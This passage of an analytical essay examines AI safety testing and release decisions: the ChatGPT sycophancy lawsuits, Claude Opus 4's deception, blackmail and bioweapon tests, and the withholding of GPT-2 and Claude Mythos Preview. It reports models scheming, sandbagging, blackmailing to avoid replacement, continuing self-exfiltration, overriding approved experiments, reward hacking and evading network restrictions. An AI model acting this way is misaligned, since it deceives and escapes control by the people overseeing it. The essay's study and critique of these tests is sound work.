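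His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI removed safeguards and cut safety testing short before releasing GPT-4o. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he got round its warnings by pretending he was developing a fictional character.

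On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the Raines' case with 11 others, so that one court could manage them together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) paused all 12 until a trial judge was appointed. OpenAI had supported coordination, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, had opposed it. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the state's Judicial Council later ordered the coordination and sent the cases to San Francisco. An undated announcement, Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, put the number of coordinated suits at 19. Tech Justice Law and Lanier both represent plaintiffs.

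The original request covered eight cases, five of them over deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of those who died, from 16 to 48, and cautions that the plaintiffs' motion is a partisan document. In that motion, the plaintiffs blame a combination of ChatGPT's features, including its memory, human-like manner and "heightened sycophancy", and claim that OpenAI sold it without reasonable safety testing. Judge Murphy found the cases complex enough to coordinate but made no finding that any of these claims was true.

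In April 2026, a federal judge made another procedural ruling, in a suit brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he let both suits continue because the two deaths raise different questions. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

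More suits followed in June 2026. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to children. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old who lived in Montreal, also sued, alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide. Carrier died on 2 July 2025, about nine weeks after OpenAI withdrew the update. Her mother alleges that Carrier told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts about 41 times, starting in January 2024, before GPT-4o existed. The flattering update was live for about five days between then and her death.

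These dates don't show that the update was harmless. A few days of encouragement could worsen a delusion or prompt a decision whose effects come much later. Withdrawing the update also didn't necessarily remove the underlying problem. OpenAI said the update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic", but not how sycophantic it was before. If the plaintiffs are right, it was already dangerously sycophantic, and a test that compared each update only with the previous version would miss that.

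The update probably reached many vulnerable people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users express suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. If the same share applied in April, that would be around 750,000 people. Among so many people, some would have died by suicide whatever the model said, so a death after long conversations with ChatGPT doesn't by itself show that the conversations caused it. To estimate the update's effect, researchers would need to compare similar users who did and didn't receive it. OpenAI published no such comparison, so the harm from the update is unknown.

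### Whether the tests or the decision failed

The case for blaming the tests is that OpenAI was checking for other dangers. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, its automated tests of behaviour gave good results, and even the uneasy testers didn't identify the fault as sycophancy. In the expected-value formula, P(found) was low because OpenAI hadn't built a test for sycophancy.

The case for blaming the decision is that the people in charge were warned about the update and let its popularity outweigh the warning. But this is weak evidence that OpenAI put money ahead of safety. Approval and heavy use are worth money to OpenAI, but user ratings are also an obvious way to find out whether a product helps people, so a company that cared only about its users could have made the same mistake. OpenAI's accounts mention neither revenue nor a deadline.

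How reasonable the decision to release the update was depends partly on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI didn't report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers are uneasy about 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. An update that made testers uneasy would then have about a 31 per cent chance of being faulty, up from 10 per cent. Positive reactions from trial users should hardly have lowered that estimate, since people were likely to enjoy a flattering model too.

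A 31 per cent chance would justify delaying the update for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed, though not abandoning it. Waiting would have done little harm, because ChatGPT already had a working model and OpenAI hadn't announced a replacement. The missing sycophancy test made the fault hard to identify, but the most avoidable failure was at P(acted on), because OpenAI considered only releasing or withholding the update when it could have investigated first.

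Catching this fault before release would have had limited benefit because OpenAI could undo it quickly. OpenAI controlled which version people used over the internet, so it could replace the update within days of noticing the problem. Better testing would have spared users about five days of flattery. A fault missed in testing could last much longer if users didn't notice it, or if anyone could download the model's weights.

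## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: three alarming test results and what each changed

Less than a month after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that an outside tester had advised against releasing an early version, and that the finished model often resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. It also said it could not rule out that the model would give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Unlike OpenAI, which had missed the flattery before release, Anthropic knew about these problems in advance. The questions here are what it did with the results and whether the tests measured anything that would matter in real use.

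### Apollo's advice against release

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside tester, to look for blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. Apollo tested an early snapshot of the model for sabotage and deception. In most tests, it told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", then put it in a situation where deceiving people would help achieve that goal.

In a summary that Anthropic printed in the card, Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept it up when questioned afterwards. The snapshot tried to write worms (programs that spread by copying themselves), fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Apollo thought the attempts to undermine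 the developers would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic.

Anthropic had already seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It blamed most of this on the snapshot following harmful system prompts far too readily. An early version given a system prompt to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets would place simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identities. While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out of training the only dataset at that stage that included harmful system prompts. They restored it, but they didn't think the omission was the whole cause, and fixing the problem also took several other changes to the training.

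This is probably the clearest benefit of testing in the card. Someone made an ordinary mistake in preparing the data, and without tests Anthropic might have shipped the result to every business that builds products on Claude. In a test that showed what could have followed, staff set the model up behind a medical advice app with instructions to sell sham treatments, and early snapshots complied almost every time.

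Testing also showed that an early snapshot of the model sometimes answered as if a fictional company had helped to train it. The story came from an earlier Anthropic experiment, and about 150,000 published transcripts from that experiment were in the training data. Extra training mostly removed the problem, but Anthropic can no longer rely on tests based on that experiment for Opus 4.

The evidence that the released version was better is fairly strong for obedience to harmful instructions, because Anthropic ran the same kind of test before and after the repair. In the sham medicine test, the final model returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. The evidence is weaker for scheming, because Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and relied on similar scenarios of its own. One AI model played the user and tried to provoke bad behaviour across 414 conversations,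 and another AI model scored the transcripts. Anthropic concluded that the final model would behave roughly like other released models in scenarios like Apollo's.

One problem with relying on this is that versions of Claude both ran the conversations and scored them. Anthropic had also used a small number of prompts from these conversations in training, which could make the test easier to pass, though it considered the effect small and added new scenarios to compensate. And it said that obedience to system prompts explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely". A fault that severe can hide a subtler one, so the best way to find out what else was wrong was to fix the severe fault and have Apollo test again.

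Some of the behaviour survived in the final model. If led to believe that it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, the model would generally continue. Anthropic had noticed this late and added training against it only near the end. It released the model anyway because it thought its security would stop any such attempt, and because the model rarely started one unprompted. In a later risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of acting autonomously in ways that would contribute to a catastrophe.

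Apollo's advice concerned a version that customers never received, so Anthropic didn't, strictly speaking, overrule it. That also makes publishing the advice weaker evidence of motive, because a company can more easily admit that an unfinished model was alarming if it can add that it has fixed the problem. The admission that nobody had repeated the tests is better evidence, since it weakens the company's case for release and few readers would have noticed if Anthropic had left it out.

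### The blackmail scenario

The most famous result in the card came from Anthropic's own staff. They asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. These implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In the system prompt, the staff told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

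Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the new system's values were different. Earlier Claude models also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic published this result together with its limits. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. In this test, staff had deliberately removed those options, so it could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. The company also said that the final model rarely took such extreme actions, almost never tried to hide them, and didn't seem to behave this way in ordinary use.

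These limits were easy to miss in news coverage. On 23 May the news site Axios published *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). The headline left out that the emails were fictional and that the model had tried less drastic steps first, though the article mentioned both.

### Was the scene built for the headline?

There is a reasonable case that it was. In June 2025 Anthropic published a fuller study of the scenario, including how staff had closed off the alternatives to blackmail. In the new version, an executive called Kyle plans to shut the AI down at five o'clock. The emails imply that colleagues have already tried to change his mind, that the chief executive and the board can't be reached in time, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. Someone trying to make an AI commit blackmail would make much the same choices. As for the charge that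 the result was inflated, a model that schemes to avoid being shut down is rather good publicity for the company that built it.

Anthropic says that giving a model only one harmful way out makes the behaviour easier to count and compare between models. If a model could misbehave in ten ways, researchers would have to find and classify all ten.

A better reply is that Anthropic never told the models to blackmail anyone, and no model misbehaved when it removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. The scenario also did not lead every model to the same outcome. Anthropic ran it 100 times on each of 16 models, in a version that gave them a goal, serving American interests, that the company was abandoning. Partly because of that extra conflict, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, compared with 84 per cent in the system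 card.

| Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 96%, Sonnet 3.6 87%, Sonnet 3.5 86%, Sonnet 4 79%, Sonnet 3.7 65%, Opus 3 51%, Haiku 3.5 10% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 80%, GPT-4.5 Preview 67%, GPT-4o 15% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta 80% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 79% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B 9% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick 0% |

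GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored differently on the same script, so the script alone did not produce the blackmail. The test measures some real difference between models, but a low score may not mean good character, because a weaker model might fail to notice that the affair gives it leverage. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 0 to 12 per cent after a small addition to the prompt, which is a reason not to read much into any exact figure.

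The models may also have recognised that the scenario was contrived and played a role in it. Anthropic checked this by telling Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real, the opposite of what one would expect if it were playing a role. This is some evidence against the idea, but what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

 

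The 96 per cent figure is how often Claude chose blackmail in one test situation, not an estimate of how often it blackmails people in ordinary use. It shows that the safety training of the time was unreliable when a model had a goal, some leverage and no acceptable alternative. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real case of a model acting against its operator in this way.

By 2026 there was something close to a real-world case. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software rejected a change proposed by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. One incident doesn't show how common this behaviour is, but it makes the staged version look less like pure theatre.

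The comparison with other companies' models also served Anthropic's interests. The blogger Simon Willison noted that the original result had attracted a lot of media attention and that Anthropic was now emphasising that the problem was not unique to its models. Fortune (2025) reported that all the leading models behaved similarly. Still, Anthropic's own model shared the top of the chart, and the company published its code so that rivals could check the figures. A company worried only about embarrassment would have been unlikely to do that unless it expected the figures to hold up.

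### What later Claude models do

Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test, never resorting to blackmail, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026. Anthropic attributes the original behaviour partly to what the models learned from the internet. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes a company post blaming online text that portrays AI as "evil and self-preserving". Anthropic's later training failed to correct the behaviour because nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats, in which the model didn't use tools, such as an email account, to do a job by itself.

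A perfect score is less reassuring if a company gets it by training on the test. Anthropic examined this by training experimental models on scenes very similar to the test, using examples in which the AI behaved well. The rate of misconduct across three staged tests, including the blackmail scene, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to 3 per cent when staff rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values.

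They then tried examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI was never under threat. These examples worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Since the examples looked nothing like the test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to situations that nobody has thought to test.

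Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenes resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenes, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Carmakers had similarly strengthened some small SUVs only on the driver's side.

Even if a model commits no blackmail in 100 runs, its true rate in that scenario could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Anthropic says its methods are not yet good enough to rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

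New test scenarios do produce new failures. Lynch and colleagues, who include an Anthropic researcher, looked for them in 2026 models from six companies. In one simulation, an AI agent at an AI company objected to an experiment that its managers had approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the five Claude models in that comparison did so secretly, but each blocked or altered the experiment without permission in between 2 and 13 of 20 runs, and told the team afterwards. That is better than blackmail, but the models still overrode the people in charge.

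The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures. They searched for interesting failures and adjusted the scenarios using particular models, so a low rate may only mean they hadn't found a version that would make that model fail. They also ran each model only 20 times.

The blackmail test did lead to changes, but only after Opus 4 was released. Anthropic says problems of this kind in the Claude 4 models showed that it had to improve its safety training, and it established new procedures that are now standard. It released Opus 4 even though the model still blackmailed engineers in 84 per cent of test runs, because it judged the situation too unusual to matter. No known harm followed, so that may have been the right decision. Most of the test's benefit went to users of later models, and applying the expected-value formula to a single release would leave that benefit out.

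### Biological weapons and the stronger safeguards

Anthropic's framework at the time had a threshold much like the later CB-1, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under the weaker ASL-2. The company focused on biology because the worst biological outcomes, such as pandemics, are so large.

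Anthropic tested for biological risk indirectly. In its main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The table shows this trial and four other tests.

| Test | What it measured | Level Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4 |
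|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | How much better people's written plans were with Claude | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Specialist red-teaming | How much the model could help with hard parts of the work, in specialists' judgement | No fixed level | Substantially more risk in some parts, but critical errors remained |
| Two long virology tasks | Whether the model could finish complex written work by itself | Below 50% safe; above 80% a sign of danger | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
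| 33 knowledge questions | How often the model beat specialists | More than 80% | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Knowledge needed in the laboratory | 22.1%, the specialists' average | Above it, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 already was |

These results are mixed. Opus 4 crossed the danger level in one of the long tasks, but did slightly worse than its predecessor on the knowledge questions, whose grading Anthropic considered unreliable. The image questions were no longer informative, because even the older model beat the specialists.

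The planning trial was closest to the real concern, but it was small. People with the internet alone averaged 25 per cent and people with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, each give or take 13 points. At the extremes of both margins, the improvement could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times, which covers both "acceptable" and "a significant added risk". Because the internet group averaged 25 per cent, even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have been only four times as good, so the trial could not have shown a fivefold improvement. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Every participant also made at least one critical error.

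Opus 4 scored 2.53 times, below the maximum Anthropic had called acceptable, so the company could have used the result to justify keeping the weaker ASL-2 protections. Anthropic decided the score was too close to that maximum to rule the danger out, and released the model under ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, scored 1.70 times and stayed under ASL-2.

Anthropic planned these safeguards before it had the test results, though. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to prepare them after launching the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose results were improving but still well below the threshold. It planned to use them for its next top model whether or not the tests showed a need. So earlier tests helped to start the work, and the tests on Opus 4 mainly gave Anthropic no reason to call it off. Preparing early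 makes a testing programme more useful, because safeguards take months to build and a company that starts only after a bad result has to either delay the release or accept more risk.

Some safeguards make the model harder to misuse. Separate AI models check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of information relevant to biological weapons. Slower checks look for anything these filters missed, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find a jailbreak that works reliably. The other safeguards protect the weights from theft, since a thief could run the model without any filters. Anthropic counts more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, so that copying something as large as a model's weights would take a long time and attract attention.

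These measures are stronger evidence of Anthropic's concern than a promise to test, but weaker than cancelling the product would have been. The filters need extra computing power, which the company describes as moderate, and sometimes block legitimate questions, so it lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions. But Anthropic kept the filters narrow, which protects its sales as well as biologists' work, and reserved the right to remove them if it later concluded that Opus 4 didn't need them.

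OpenAI took the same precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Because two rivals took it within about two months, it is less likely that Anthropic did so merely to stand out. This doesn't show that either company's tests were right, because both companies relied heavily on the assumption that a model that does well on written tests might help someone in a laboratory.

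### Do the biology tests predict danger?

The best evidence on this comes from a laboratory trial run that same summer, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with safety filters off. Participants came to a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempted five tasks that together represent much of the work of making a virus. Nobody taught them how, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

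The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to support any conclusion, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

AI users did seem to get further along the way. They had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without AI. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. AI users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

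Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect might be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They put the chance that AI helps at all at about 85 per cent.

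The trial was too small to prove that Anthropic had raised a false alarm. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work turned out to be much harder. Because so few people succeeded without AI, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence. Even Anthropic's figure of 2.53 times is just inside the interval for a single task, although that figure measures the quality of written plans, not success in the lab.

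The trial does undermine the inference from written test results to practical danger. Models that beat specialists on written questions made little visible difference to whether novices finished the work. The researchers suggest that novices, unlike specialists, often can't spot a wrong answer or ask a better question. The models frequently gave wrong details in one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from a description. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and AI users found it less helpful in the last week than in the second week.

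Anthropic had admitted much of this uncertainty in the Opus 4 card. It said it didn't know how much hands-on skill mattered compared with knowledge, or how its planning trial translated into real help, and that it had funded longer studies to find out. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. This funding is some evidence against the charge that companies exaggerate the danger of their models, because companies that wanted to do so had little reason to pay for an experiment that might show the danger was smaller. But they would also have been glad to learn that their products were safe.

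The precaution could still have been right. To use invented numbers, if the safeguards cost $50 million a year and halved the chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of harm, they would pay for themselves as long as the chance without them was above one in ten thousand a year. Neither the planning trial nor the laboratory trial can show whether it is, so the decision depends mainly on what the safeguards cost and how much harm an attack would do. This reasoning justifies a filter much more easily than withholding a model altogether.

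The trial is weak evidence in either direction about the models of 2026. These models are more capable than those tested, some specialised biology systems make far fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people have more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. But a better model doesn't give anyone manual skill, and a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants. Higher scores on written biology tests in a 2026 system card are therefore some reason for more concern, but much less than the scores alone suggest.

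A new trial with current models would help a great deal, but nobody could run one before every release. While this eight-week trial was running, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the results came out six months after it ended. Developers will have to keep relying on quicker tests, with an occasional laboratory trial to show how far those tests can be trusted.

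## GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: two models withheld as too dangerous

After alarming tests, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. A developer can also withhold a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in February 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both companies announced their decisions, and critics accused them of advertising the models. The two cases were easy to compare because Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and was running Anthropic by 2026. But the evidence of danger is far better for Mythos than it ever was for GPT-2.

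### GPT-2

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet it could write several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead.

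In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted a plan to release the model in stages. It had already published a version 8 per cent of the full size in February. The next version was about a quarter of the full size, and the August version had 774 million weights, about half of the full model's 1,558 million. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or misuse of the half-size version changed its mind.

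OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and that readers thought the full model's text was only marginally more credible than the half-size model's.

Many researchers had called the original announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI had shown off some of the model's best writing and attracted headlines about a dangerous AI, while leaving other researchers unable to check how capable or dangerous the model was. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of hyping the model and spreading fear while making the work harder to reproduce. Withholding the model was also of limited use, because by August two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and released their own copy at about the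 full size.

Hindsight supports the critics about GPT-2 itself. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and no known wave of fraud or propaganda has come from it. The lack of misuse before then is weaker evidence, because few people had the full model.

It doesn't follow that OpenAI was insincere, or even that it was wrong to wait. In February 2019 nobody had seen what people would do with such a model, and a developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded. Waiting nine months inconvenienced researchers but cost OpenAI very little money, since it wasn't selling GPT-2. The delay was therefore a reasonable precaution, but it is poor evidence of motive, because a company that only wanted attention could have waited just as easily.

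### Three days of training undone

Anthropic's testing changed Mythos Preview well before the company announced it. Anthropic confirmed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had undone three days of the model's training in February.

The model was then in reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. Staff saw signs of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without properly doing the task. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, changed the training tasks, and resumed training.

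This is a good example of a developer acting on what it found. The developer lost only three days, whereas a habit of writing for the grader could have been hard to remove later. But the decision isn't strong evidence of concern for the public. A model that pads its answers to please a grader is also a worse product, so a purely commercial company would have had reason to do the same.

The way Anthropic disclosed the rollback is a little more informative. The April system card has a section on the model's behaviour during training, but the rollback isn't in it. A company that rolled back a model for publicity would presumably have mentioned it at the launch. Anthropic disclosed it almost five months later, in a post responding to incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems, when it had an obvious reason to show that it had been careful.

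The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults, including ones that allowed cheating. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic also reported in the system card that the model had got round network restrictions during training to download data that gave it a shortcut, succeeding in about 0.01 per cent of episodes.

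Anthropic called the final version of Mythos Preview its best-behaved model yet, though in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests it found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest risk of harmful independent action of any it had released, because its rare mistakes could do more damage. But this risk wasn't the main reason Anthropic withheld it.

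### What Anthropic claimed on 7 April

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find zero-days, which are flaws the software's developers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser, and write code to exploit them. They said they had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks.

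They put the model in a container, isolated from the internet, with a program and its source code, and asked it to find a security flaw. Each copy of the model started from a different file. The files Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws went first. The copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was real and worth reporting.

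The best-known result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can acknowledge which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of an acknowledged range was valid, but not the start. An attacker could choose a starting number so far away that the computer's arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD then treated the start as both before a gap and after the last piece received. It would delete the only gap on the list, try to attach a new one to the entry it had just deleted, and crash.

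Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way, but not take it over. Another flaw that Anthropic publicised, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, was less serious still. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. In their more alarming examples, the model wrote an exploit that gave a stranger complete control of a machine running one of FreeBSD's file-sharing services, and it combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

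The clearest comparison with an earlier model comes from a test using known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But the test left out some of the defences of a real copy of Firefox, and Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When staff removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

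Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. In a footnote to the system card, the company wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and it rated the catastrophic risks that the policy covers as low. Because the decision was voluntary, it is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than following its own rules would have been, but it gives outsiders no assurance that the company would do the same again.

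### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that gave selected defenders access to the model. The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but didn't block the ones its filters flagged, because defenders sometimes have to do the same things as attackers.

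Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped eventually to release equally capable models at scale, so from the beginning this was partly a delayed launch. It first wanted to develop better safeguards and test them on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

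### How the claims held up

In April outsiders had to take much of this on trust, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws and publishing the others would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes (short codes calculated from a document) of some of the secret reports. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so that anyone could recalculate the hash and check that it matched. A match would prove that the report existed in April, but not that the flaw in it mattered.

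Anthropic also paid security contractors to review 198 of the reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. But the contractors worked for Anthropic, which normally sent them the flaws that looked most severe, so the results might not have held for the thousands of reports nobody had checked.

A larger check six weeks later found that the model overestimated the severity of real flaws much more often than the April review had suggested. According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as claimed. So about 9 per cent were false alarms, and about three in ten of the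 real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws still looks right. If the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 describe real flaws of high or critical severity. The partners said they had found more than ten thousand others in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview on Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

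The UK AI Security Institute tested a different claim, that the model could carry out attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

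Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough measure of the model's true success rate, which could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The bigger limitation is that the simulated company was an easy target, because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

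### The sceptics

Heidy Khlaaf, who had called Anthropic's nuclear filter security theatre, objected that the April announcement gave no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that aren't real. If most reports are wrong, a tool that produces thousands of them burdens the people who have to read them. Anthropic had an answer for errors in how a program uses memory, because an automatic tool can confirm those. But her objection was valid in April, because the contractors' agreement about severity was no substitute for an overall rate.

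The May figure of about 9 per cent mostly addresses her point, but it is an average. The rate can be much worse in software that people have already checked thoroughly, because when few real flaws remain, even a careful search will produce mostly false alarms. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data that is among the most heavily audited in the world. Only one was real, and it was of low severity.

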